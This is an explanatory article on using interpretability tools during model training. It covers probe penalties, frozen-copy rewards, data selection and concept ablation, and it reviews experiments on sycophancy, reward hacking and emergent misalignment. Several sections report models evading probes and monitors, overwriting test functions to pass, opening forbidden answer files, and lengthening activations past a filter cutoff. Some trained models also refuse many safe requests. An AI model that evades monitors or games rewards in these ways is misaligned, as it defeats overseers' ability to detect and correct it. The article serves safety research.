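# Using interpretability to shape what a model learns without penalizing a detector

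## What is the difference between penalizing a detector and shaping what a model learns?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network represents concepts in its internal numbers and uses them to produce an answer. Most interpretability tools are for inspecting a finished model, but some researchers also use them during training. They can train the model to lower a tool's reading, or they can use what the tool has found to change the training data, the internal numbers or the weight updates. The choice matters to anyone who later wants to inspect the model with the same tool.

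An experiment with a small language model shows the kind of problem these methods address. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2b-it, meaning they trained the already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. The examples were problems about the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers. In some, the user asked for a GCD. In others, the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the assistant to confirm it. A model could fit these confirmation requests perfectly by working out the GCD and checking the user's answer against it, or by always agreeing with the user. The fine-tuned model got better at GCD problems and at modular arithmetic, which was not in the training data. It also became more sycophantic, confirming more wrong claims about mathematics and, to a lesser extent, about capital cities and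 medicine, even where it answered correctly when asked directly.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from those in the examples. The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If "agree" and "compute" lower the loss equally well, the loss does not favour the wanted rule. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) call this underspecification in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, meaning that the training objective does not determine how the model should solve the task.

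Azarbal and colleagues tried to fix the problem with better data by mixing in examples where the assistant corrects a wrong claim about a capital city. That did not reliably stop the sycophancy, and only corrections about GCD problems protected the model on GCD questions. A developer who relies on corrective examples therefore has to know beforehand where the bad rule will show up. A person reading this data could have guessed that, as the researchers point out, but might not be able to with subtler data.

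### What the tools measure

For each piece of text, every layer of the network computes an activation, a vector of numbers *h*. To find where the model represents agreement with a false claim, one can collect activations from texts where the assistant agrees with such a claim and from texts where it corrects one, average each group, and subtract:

*v* = (mean of *h* with the concept − mean of *h* without it), scaled to length 1.

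This *v* is a concept direction, and the product *v·h* gives the amount of the concept in a new activation. A linear probe has a similar form, *z(h) = w·h + b*, where a positive score means the concept is present. But fitting chooses *w* to separate the two groups as accurately as possible, so *w* can differ from *v*. For example, a probe may put weight on a coordinate unrelated to agreement because subtracting it cancels noise. Fel and colleagues stress this difference because a direction that detects a concept well may not be the direction along which the concept varies, which is the one needed to change the concept.

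Unlike probes and differences of means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need someone to name a concept first. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. People or other models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. The same dictionary can break down a gradient. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), an essay by a company that develops interpretability tools, uses the example of a text in which a model does basic mathematics while talking like a pirate. For each SAE feature, the company computes the inner product of the feature's direction with the gradient at the activations, weights it by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. The results show that training on this example would strengthen arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging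 language and transitional phrases that begin with "So". The same analysis of the GCD data might show agreement rising alongside arithmetic before anyone had tested the model on a wrong claim.

### The warnings of 2022 and 2025

One way to use a sycophancy probe is to train the model until the probe no longer detects sycophancy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to this kind of training in 2022, in a list that survives in edited form as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He argued that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

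Zvi Mowshowitz turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). If a model produces an output X by a method M, and developers analyse M with a technique T, they may train on X but never on M or T, because T is how they detect misbehaviour. He was responding to an OpenAI experiment on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalizing "bad thoughts" in this text left most of the misbehaviour in place but removed the signs of intent from the reasoning. The detector was a language model reading text, so the result applies to probes only by analogy. In later experiments with probes, models evaded detection in some set-ups but not in others.

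Both warnings rest on the fact that a probe's score becomes weaker evidence about a model once developers use the probe to train or select models. Suppose a probe gives a low score to 95 of 100 honest models and 5 of 100 sycophantic ones. A low score is then evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1. If a developer trains every model until it gets a low score, the honest and sycophantic models all score low, and the ratio falls to 1 to 1. Training may well have made some of the models honest, but the probe can no longer identify which ones. The same thing happens more slowly when a developer trains several versions without the probe and releases whichever one scores lowest. This is the reason for a held-out audit, which uses tools that played no part in training the model or in choosing between versions of it.

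Neel Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), describes this as the hope of using interpretability as a test set, and doubts that today's tools are good enough for that. Goodfire proposes using tools that need little compute, such as SAEs, for training and slower, more expressive ones for testing. Its essay acknowledges that tools may fail together if they rely on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts. A second linear probe on the same layer, for example, is hardly independent of the first.

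### How internals enter training

Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, lists four ways to use a model's internals in training: adding a probe's score to the loss, adding it to the reward, altering activations, and doing any of these while regularly retraining the interpretability tool. Data selection and gradient masking are two more. The methods differ in how much information passes from the tool to the weights, and in whether training ever rewards the model for a low detector score.

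| Method | What passes from the tool to the weights | Pressure on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score in the loss | The direction that lowers the score, at every token | Direct |
| Probe score in the reward | One number per sampled answer or passage | Indirect |
| Altered activations | A concept direction, with no score | Absent |
| Data selection | Which examples stay, and how much each counts | Absent if the tool reads a fixed model; indirect if it picks among the trained model's own outputs |
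| Gradient masks | Which parameters each example can change | Absent, unless a detector's verdict on the model in training sets the mask |
| Any of these with a retrained tool | The same kind of information, from a tool that follows the model | Same kind; where there is a score, it falls on a succession of detectors |

**Probe score in the loss.** Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, give this method in a plain form. At each step the model writes answers, and a probe scores the activation *hₜ* of every token, a token being a word or part of one. With a single linear probe, the added loss is the average over tokens of

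max(0, 1 + *z(hₜ)*), where *z(h) = w·h + b*.

A token adds no loss once its score falls to −1. Above that, the gradient of the token's loss with respect to the activation is *w*, so each update pushes the activation along −*w*, the direction that lowers this probe's score fastest. The nonlinear probes first pass *h* through a small learned layer, so for them the push depends on the activation's value. A second loss term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts. In the GCD example, this kind of training could lower the sycophancy score while the model still writes the same "yes, that's right" under a wrong answer.

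**Probe score in the reward.** In reinforcement learning the model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more likely. Fel and colleagues write out the gradient of a probe penalty in a way that shows what changes. In simplified form, with one score *s* for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, a cost *ρ(s)*, and *π(y|x)* for the probability that the model gives that answer, the gradient is

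E[*ρ(s)* ∇log *π(y|x)*] + E[*ρ′(s)* ∇*s*].

The first term of the gradient makes high-scoring answers rarer, while the second lowers the probe's score for an answer without changing the answer. Putting the score in the loss and backpropagating through the probe adds the second term. Putting the score in the reward keeps only the first, so the weight update uses a single number, with no information about which direction in activation space produced it.

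Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, defends a design in which the reward updates a system's desires but never the beliefs that the interpretability tool reads, so no gradient works directly against the tool. He then qualified his argument, because this design weakens the pressure to evade the tool but does not remove it. Suppose the system has one way of deceiving that the tool detects and another that it misses. No gradient would build the undetected way from nothing, but if it arises by chance, the reward makes it more frequent. A version that the tool only partly detects can also serve as a step towards it.

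It also matters which model the probe reads. If it reads the model being trained, its score for a given answer can still drift as the weights change. Goodfire describes using a frozen copy of the original model in its work on hallucinations. The score for a fixed text then cannot change, so only different wording can lower it. Some uses of a probe's score don't involve training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) also used probes to rank up to 256 sampled corrections for each hallucination and keep the best. This doesn't change the weights unless someone then fine-tunes the model on the selected corrections.

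Mowshowitz thinks any use of a monitor's information that affects a model adds some pressure, however slight the use. For example, the OpenAI researchers he quotes suggest that a developer who fixes only the loopholes the monitor reveals may be favouring the ones it misses, though they had found no empirical evidence of this.

Altering activations during training involves no score. Concept ablation removes the component along the concept direction *v*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v·h*)*v*. Steering adds the direction with strength *α*, giving *h* + *αv*. The loss is the ordinary task loss, computed through the altered activations. In the GCD example, ablation would make "agree" harder to use while the model trains on the confirmation requests. Steering would supply the agreement, so the weights would need to change less to produce it.

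"Absent" in the table means only that training never rewards a low detector reading. The model's representation of the concept can still change. Goodfire says that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns pirate speech another way. Every training text is in pirate speech, so the model can't fully reduce the loss without learning it. The GCD data are different because "compute" fits them as well as "agree" does. Nanda argues that gradient descent tends to find the easiest solution, so when a wanted rule also fits the data, an intervention only has to be harder to get around than the wanted rule is to learn. When no such rule exists, the intervention has to block every way around it that training could find. Goodfire calls staying in the easier situation "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients.

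One result from Azarbal and colleagues fits this account. They projected the gradients from the GCD data to keep them from interfering with gradients from the corrective examples. This gave the best balance of mathematics and honesty among the methods they plotted, though the error bars were wide, with six training runs per method. The operation also differs in detail from the one Goodfire describes.

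A developer can also use an interpretability tool to find the training examples that teach agreement, then drop them, give them less weight, or write counterexamples. The model then trains only on the altered data. If the tool reads a fixed model on fixed texts before training starts, its output does not depend on the activations of the model in training, so training puts no pressure on that model to evade the tool. If the tool instead chooses among answers that the model in training has just produced, this is reinforcement learning with a cruder reward, and it puts indirect pressure on the model to evade the tool.

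Gradient routing masks gradients so that chosen examples update only chosen parts of the network. A developer could send the gradients from the confirmation requests into a small add-on module and remove the module afterwards. The developer has to label each example and choose which parameters it updates, but can do both without a detector. Masks can also be combined with rewards. A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested using interpretability-based rewards to update only the parameters responsible for desires, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters.

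Libon and colleagues compared frozen probes with probes that they updated after every training step. A model can easily evade a frozen probe by shifting its activations across the probe's fixed boundary. An updated probe follows the shift, so this evasion stops working. One objection is that updating the probe trains the model against many probes instead of one. Nanda expects that a developer who trained against a frozen probe could probably fit a new one afterwards, but he thinks repeated retraining would likely produce models whose representations no probe reads easily. Libon and colleagues report that fresh linear probes still worked after training against updated ones, so the objection does not always hold.

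### Three checks on a trained model

Whether a detector "still works" depends on how much of it may change. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels of monitoring, three of which recur in the experiments that follow.

- *Original probe*: the same *w* and *b* as before training, applied to the trained model's activations.
- *Refitted probe*: a new linear probe, fitted to labelled activations from the trained model at the same layer.
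- *Nonlinear probe*: a new probe at the same layer that can draw a curved boundary, usually a small neural network.

Their two looser levels allow a probe on another layer, or a separate model that reads only the input or output. The separate model can catch bad behaviour but does not show what the shaped model represents.

Researchers usually report each check as an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If the original probe fails and a refitted one succeeds, the concept has moved to another direction. If linear probes fail and a nonlinear one succeeds, the concept is still in the layer, but no straight boundary separates it. For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, with sycophantic answers at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), honest ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and all four points equally common.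 Both groups average to (0, 0), and every linear probe scores an AUROC of 0.5. A nonlinear probe that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every sycophantic answer and −1 for every honest one, so its AUROC is 1.0.

Fel and colleagues saw something similar in an image model. They tried to erase information about the background of bird photographs using LEACE, which equalizes the average activations with and without a concept. At the layer they edited, the original direction then scored 0.44 and a refitted linear probe 0.59, roughly what LEACE should achieve by construction, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98.

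If all three fail, either the layer no longer represents the concept or it does so in a form that the nonlinear probe could not learn. No finite set of probes can rule out the second possibility. Even if a refitted probe succeeds, a monitor that was fixed before training and never updated may miss the concept. Refitting requires labelled examples from the trained model, and an auditor who has no reason to distrust the original probe may never collect them.

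### Behaviour and readability

Whether the model still confirms wrong answers is a separate question from whether a probe can still detect sycophancy in it. Azarbal and colleagues measured the model's behaviour by presenting it with false claims and counting how often it agreed, using only cases where it had demonstrated knowledge of the truth. AUROC instead measures how well the probe detects sycophancy.

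The best outcome is usually a model that no longer confirms wrong answers but whose activations still make the concept easy to read. A good tutor notices when a pupil is hoping for a yes but still corrects a wrong answer, and a model has to recognise that a request is harmful in order to refuse it. Fel and colleagues distinguish expression, the presence of a concept in outputs or activations, from reliance, the dependence of the model's answer on that concept. For example, a résumé screener may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. Erasing the concept from the activations removes information that an auditor could have used and that the model may have needed.

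If the behaviour persists and a probe still detects it, people can see that training has failed. Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz feared a model that keeps confirming wrong answers after the probes have stopped detecting this behaviour. Many papers call this obfuscation. Fel and colleagues prefer "circumvention" because "obfuscation" suggests an intent to conceal, and gradient descent only lowers the loss. They also warn that neither a lower training penalty nor the failure of a particular detector proves the unwanted behaviour is gone. A fall in a probe's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.60 may be acceptable if sycophancy has dropped from 60% to 5% on questions unlike the training data, but if sycophancy is still at 60%, training has disabled the probe without reducing the behaviour.

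## What happens to a detector when its score is penalized?

A model can lower a penalty on a probe's score by showing the unwanted behaviour less often, or by showing it just as often with activations that score lower. Suppose a model cheats on half its attempts at a task, and a probe gives every cheating attempt a score of 2 and every honest one a score of 0. A penalty equal to the score then averages 1. The average falls to 0.1 if the model cheats on only 5% of attempts, or if it still cheats on half of them but each cheating attempt scores 0.2. The training loss is the same in both cases.

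### The two terms of the gradient

These two ways of lowering the penalty correspond to the two terms of its gradient given earlier. For a prompt *x*, the expected penalty is a sum over all possible answers *y*:

*J* = Σ *π(y|x)* *ρ(s(y))*

As before, *π* is the answer's probability, *s* its score and *ρ* the cost. A change in the weights changes both *π* and *s*, so the product rule gives

∇*J* = Σ *ρ(s)* ∇*π(y|x)* + Σ *π(y|x)* *ρ′(s)* ∇*s(y)*.

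Because ∇*π* = *π* ∇log *π*, both sums are averages over the model's own answers, so training can estimate them by sampling. The first, the sampling term, makes heavily penalized answers rarer, and the second, the activation term, lowers the detector's score for the same words.

When the score is part of the reward, its gradient keeps only the sampling term. In code, this means detaching the score, so that the training software treats it as a constant when computing the gradient and ∇*s* is zero.

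Some methods have only the activation term. This is true when the model trains on a fixed set of texts, because the training involves no sampling. It is also true of the loss that Libon and colleagues write down, which sends gradients through the scores of answers the model has already sampled but does not directly make those answers less likely. The model's behaviour changes only because the layers above the probe turn the altered activations into different text.

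### With and without a gradient through the probe

Fel and colleagues tested the penalty with and without the activation term on Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of attempts at one problem and rewards each relative to the rest. The model reads the numbers from one file. The target is in a second file, which the prompt forbids the model to open. The prompt gives only a range, and the target is always the lowest number in it. A model can therefore earn the full reward by learning this pattern or by opening the forbidden file, which the researchers call peeking.

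One detector was a probe fitted to the original model's activations at permitted and forbidden file calls. Another was a difference of means computed from unrelated software tasks. For each attempt, they took the detector's highest score, compared it with the scores of the other attempts in the group, and subtracted a multiple of the difference from the reward. They ran each method three times for 150 updates.

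Without a penalty, peeking rose from about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalizing a random direction made no difference. Discarding the peeking attempts before each update worked in only one of three runs. When a real detector's score was penalized, peeking almost disappeared within about ten updates, and the models ended up solving 96–98% of the problems honestly. Both results held whether or not gradients passed through the score.

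The researchers gave each trained model texts that the original model had written and applied the original probe to the resulting activations. The probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on forbidden and permitted calls, where 0.5 is guessing) fell from 0.98 to 0.57 when training used gradients through the probe, but only to 0.87–0.90 when it didn't. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97–0.98 in every case, so the concept had moved to another direction but was still easy to read.

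Using the same texts throughout isolates the change in activations, but it does not test whether the probe would catch a new way of cheating that the trained model had found. Refitting the probe was also easy here because a log records whether the model opened the file. Labels for deception or bad intent would be much harder to get.

The improvement carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file, a task the models had not trained on. The original model looked at the file in 30% of puzzles, the model trained without a penalty in 99%, and the penalized models in at most 0.4%. The version whose score was computed by a separate frozen model had the highest rate of honest solutions, 71%. But that frozen model was Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the model being trained, so the advantage may have come from the scorer's size.

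In a second set of experiments, the detector's score was the only reward. Fel and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct without its refusal behaviour, with one run per setting. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 on a set of harmful requests, and counted how many safe requests that merely look dangerous each model still answered.

| Training | Harmfulness | Safe requests answered | Original probe's AUROC |
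|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Preference pairs chosen by a text judge | 0.25 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Imitation of the answers a text judge rates least harmful | 0.27 | 94% | 0.87 |
| Gradients through a continuously updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the trained model's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Llama showed the same pattern. Gradients through the probe left harmfulness at 0.19 and the original probe at 0.52, while the frozen copy's reward left them at 0.01 and 0.85. The rewards were therefore better for both safety and monitoring, but they also made the models refuse more. Models trained with the frozen copy's reward refused 14–20% of safe requests, compared with 2–10% for those trained with the probe loss. The researchers had chosen the least harmful version of each model that still answered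 at least 80% of these requests, and the two rewarded Mistral models in the table only just met that threshold. On safe requests not used in this selection, the Mistral model rewarded by the frozen copy answered 67%, down from 91% before training.

The methods in the table differ in more than the route of the gradient, so Fel and colleagues ran a more direct test. They started with a training loss that used only a frozen copy, then added the probe loss on the trained model's own activations. With this addition, the original probe's AUROC was 0.67 rather than 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 rather than 0.84 on Llama. This is the best evidence that the added term causes the erosion, although it comes from a single run per setting.

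Moving the old monitor to another layer would have helped little. The probe loss was applied at layer 19, but the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards because the gradient passes through the earlier layers. In a run of 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still scored 0.83–0.87.

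### What a refitted probe recovers

Libon and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that training against continuously updated probes preserves monitorability. This is compatible with the 0.64 in the table, which comes from the same method, because their conclusion rests on refitted linear probes, taken at the best layer. These scored 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values before training. Fel and colleagues also got 0.84–0.86 from new probes in their version of the experiment, so the two groups agree that the concept remains linearly readable. The later results also show that the monitor fitted before training becomes unreliable.

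Libon and colleagues fitted the new probes to existing labelled answers, not to answers the trained models had written. The check shows that a model still separates harmful from harmless text that it didn't write. An auditor would also want to know whether the model separates its own harmful answers from its harmless ones, but there is little data to test this when the model now produces few harmful answers.

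The training changed behaviour, often in odd ways. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. At most 1% of answers to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many answers were disrupted text, especially on Mistral. Libon and colleagues note that a probe loss does not specify what a good answer looks like. A sampling term at least reinforces answers the model already gives, and refusals get low harm scores, which probably explains why the rewarded models refused so much. The results for honesty were cleaner. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the detector, and its answers stayed coherent.

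The long runs by Fel and colleagues also show how a model can escape even an updated probe. To guard against outliers, their training code ignored any token whose activation was more than twice the usual length. Training through the probe made activations longer until some passed this limit and were no longer penalized, which could make the measured loss low.

### Erosion without direct pressure

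Removing the activation term does not guarantee that a probe will keep working. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two training objectives on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model without safety training. The first was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The original model generated five replies to each toxic comment. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred answer, and the one with the highest became the rejected answer. The second objective was ordinary fine-tuning on toxic comments, with a penalty that sent gradients through a frozen probe.

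DPO on pairs chosen by one probe reduced toxic replies from 23% to 14%. That probe still had an AUROC of 0.977, and new probes reached 0.926. When a text classifier chose the pairs instead, toxic replies fell to 11%, but new probes reached only 0.770. Readability therefore fell most in the version that used no probe in training. In the fine-tuning experiment, the penalty had little effect on behaviour. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without it and to 35% with it, while the AUROC of the training probes was 0.974 without it and 0.942–0.958 with it. The penalty acted on fixed texts, so it had only the activation term, and the model could reduce the score without learning to write anything different.

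Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the features a probe reads because the model needs them to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, whereas classifier-based pairs give it no such incentive. But in both versions the model receives only pairs of texts, not a score, so any incentive has to come from which texts the probe selected. The probe selected them before training began, so the trained model's activations could not affect the selection. This DPO training is therefore closer to data selection than to penalizing a score. The evidence is also weak, as the researchers acknowledge, because they ran each version once. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies.

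*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what the developers intended. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B worked on medium and hard programming problems but could also pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. A probe trained on other data flagged suspected cheating, and each flagged answer lost reward. No gradient passed through the probe. Each experiment used ten random seeds, and most runs with this penalty still ended in reward hacking.

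To separate two kinds of evasion, the researchers also gave the trained model's answers to the original model. If the probe misses a cheating answer even on the original model's activations, the wording is enough to evade it. If the same answer scores lower on the trained model than on the original, the activations have changed. The models first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had always missed. Their activations shifted only after cheating had become common. This shift lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

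This result weakens the claim that a detached score is safe. It fits Byrnes's point that a reward can make an undetected form of a behaviour more common once that form arises by chance. Any update could produce such a form, because making some answers more likely also changes weights that the activations depend on. Some of the shift may not come from the penalty, because ordinary training also changes representations.

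Wong and colleagues also trained a probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe as a penalty, cheating did not break out and the scores did not drift. With seven other seeds, which mainly change the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but its score drifted by 0.32. Much as in Countdown, the detector was becoming less reliable even though the behaviour looked fine.

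### Why the results differ

In Countdown, an honest strategy was easy to learn because the answer was always the lowest number in the range. In the programming experiment, the model solved only about 35% of problems honestly when cheating began to rise sharply. Wong and colleagues estimate that, against a monitor that is right 90% of the time and makes random mistakes, cheating would earn an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. Harder problems would lower the reward for honest attempts. When they included easier problems, cheating fell both with and without a monitor.

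The pattern of a detector's mistakes also matters. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real probes and language-model judges of equal or higher accuracy. A model cannot learn to exploit random errors, but it can learn that a judge tends to accept a certain kind of answer. When a judge supplied the penalty, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test results rose from 5% to 21%. Peeking in Countdown is a single action, opening a named file, so a model has much less room to disguise it.

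Wong and colleagues found that when a monitor's penalty contributed more to the training signal, it suppressed cheating more but taught evasion more often, because the monitor then dominated the reward. One common restraint is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's. *hacktrace* (2026) combined a KL penalty with probe penalties on Qwen3-8B, and judges classed only 2–3% of the passing attempts during training as cheating. Wong and colleagues used a KL penalty too and still saw evasion, so adding one is not enough to prevent it. The *hacktrace* experiments also measured how much of the probe penalty fell on honest solutions. That share can be large even for an accurate probe if most attempts are honest.

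Some of the disagreement comes from differences in measurement. Wong and colleagues report the change in a probe's average score on answers the models wrote in training, while Fel and colleagues report how well the probe separates two classes of fixed texts (AUROC). If every score falls by 0.3, the AUROC stays the same because the ranking has not changed, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold would miss cases it used to catch. Other researchers have deliberately trained models to evade probes, and some kinds of probe withstood this much better than others.

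### Scoring with a frozen copy

If the reward is computed from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, the trained model cannot evade the detector by changing its own activations. *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, used this design to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Probes pick out doubtful claims in the answers of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model, which then has to maintain, retract or correct each one. Other probes read the original model's activations to estimate the probability that a retraction or correction has solved the problem. The reward multiplies this estimate by two ratings from the original model, one for whether the text is legible and one for whether it is on topic. An unreadable answer therefore earns little even if it gets a high probe score.

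The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but only 10 points of that reduction came from training the model to hallucinate less in its unaided answers. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which also made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from fixing the flagged claims. The reduction was not due to the trained model making fewer claims, since it averaged 63.4 per answer, compared with 63.6 before training.

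Prasad and colleagues also ran the reward probes on the trained model's activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The chosen corrections were about as good as those chosen by running the probes on the original model. This is encouraging for monitoring, but it comes from one run of 360 training steps, and the researchers say more optimization might change the result.

The longer harmfulness runs by Fel and colleagues suggest what more optimization can do. After 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama with a frozen copy as scorer, harmfulness was still 0.01 and the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85. But the models now answered harmful requests with long moralizing passages or strings of refusal phrases, and answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests. The detector still worked, but the models had learned to produce text that it scored as harmless. These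 runs had a KL penalty but no ratings for legibility or relevance, so they do not show that the hallucination method would fail the same way. Fel and colleagues conclude that a frozen scorer still needs a limit on how much the text can change, such as a KL or length constraint.

The frozen copy is also limited because its score depends only on the text. If one model gives an answer sincerely and another gives the same answer for a bad reason, both receive the same score. Libon and colleagues wanted to train on internals partly because a model can produce aligned-looking answers without having learned the intended behaviour, and a frozen copy cannot detect that difference unless it affects the wording. It can still extract more from the wording than an ordinary judge does. When Prasad and colleagues used probes to choose among 256 corrections, the choices were correct nearly 15 percentage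 points more often than when they used the same model's written grades.

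## What does removing a concept during fine-tuning do, and does the concept come back?

In concept ablation fine-tuning, developers remove a concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning and stop removing it afterward. Casademunt and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2025. Later researchers have tested versions of it and worked out when the removed concept comes back in simplified networks.

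### From directions to a projection

The developer starts with a set of candidate directions. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, write that the original method took them from the features of a sparse autoencoder and from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the directions come from comparing the original model with a fine-tuned copy, so the fine-tuning has to go wrong once before the developer can prevent it.

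Nadaf avoided this by taking directions from the original model alone. The model wrote an answer, then read it twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. The words of the answer are identical, so any difference in the model's activations comes from the description. Directions from four unrelated subjects overlapped far more than expected by chance, which suggests that the model represents a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject.

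Someone then has to decide which directions represent an unwanted concept. In the GCD example, they would pick the directions for agreement, not the ones for arithmetic.

The chosen directions, scaled to length 1 and made perpendicular to one another, become the columns of a matrix *A*. In every forward pass of fine-tuning, the activation *z* at the chosen layer gives way to

*h* = (*I* − *AA*ᵀ)*z*,

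where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The product *A*ᵀ*z* gives the amount of each unwanted concept, and multiplying by *A* turns those amounts back into a vector to subtract. For example, take *z* = (2, 1) and a single direction (0.6, 0.8). The amount of the concept is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so *h* = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). Measuring the concept again in *h* gives 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

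Ablating a linear probe's direction may remove very little of a concept, so it matters how the developer estimates the direction. In a small network, Fel and colleagues projected out the direction of a linear probe they had fitted to an unwanted feature. A new linear probe could still read the feature perfectly, and the network's accuracy did not change. When they instead projected out the direction along which the activations varied with the feature, linear probes could no longer read it.

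The layers above the projection receive *h* instead of *z*, and the model trains on the ordinary task loss. After training, the developer removes the projection, and the finished model runs on *z*. Drake and Eberstadt report that the original experiments evaluated models with the projection removed.

### Why the model may learn another rule

While the projection is in place, the layers above it cannot read agreement from the removed directions, so a rule that depends on those directions does not lower the loss. Computing the GCD does lower it, so the weight updates strengthen that computation instead. When the projection is removed, the model already fits the data by calculating the GCD, and training has not taught the upper layers to act on agreement. Nanda's argument about finding the easiest solution applies here. He co-authored the original method and says only that it "seems to somewhat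 work."

Drake and Eberstadt give a similar explanation for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Suppose the examples are code with hidden security flaws. The model can learn to write that kind of code, or it can become more like a malicious character, which makes flawed code more likely but also changes its answers on other topics. Ablation removes the second option, which is a shortcut to fitting the examples.

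Their experiments suggest that the shortcut matters most when training is limited in how it can change the model. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, and 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when every weight was trainable. They argue that a model with enough freedom can learn the narrow task directly and gains little from the malicious character.

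### Results on emergent misalignment

The largest reported effect comes from Nadaf, who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice while projecting the reckless-speaker directions out of the activations. On unrelated questions, a judge model rated 27.7% of answers misaligned without the projection and 0.0% with it. Projecting out the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the reckless-speaker directions also made the answers more coherent, so the model was not avoiding misalignment by writing nonsense.

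The random directions are a weak comparison because directions that a model uses heavily can carry a much larger part of each activation than random ones. Nadaf did not run a control matched for this. The reckless-speaker directions also overlapped with the direction that represents the model's usual assistant character, so the projection might have worked by damaging that character. But when Nadaf removed the overlapping part and repeated the experiment, the rate was still 0.0%.

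A projection that stays active during evaluation can suppress a behaviour that the weights have learned. Nadaf measured this effect by projecting the directions out of an already misaligned model while it generated text, which removed 36% of the misalignment. An active projection could therefore explain part of a fall to zero, but most of the fall would have to come from what the model learned in training.

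A large drawback of the projection was that it also suppressed what the model was trained to do. Nadaf's score for how often the model gave bad advice in its training subject fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Both measures use the same judge ratings, so anything that makes answers look better overall automatically lowers this score. Still, the result makes sense if the removed directions represent a reckless adviser, because the training texts consist of such an adviser's answers. Unlike the GCD data, they contain no desired rule for the model to learn instead. The experiment therefore shows that a projection can stop a model from learning a behavior, but not that it can lead the model to learn a better one.

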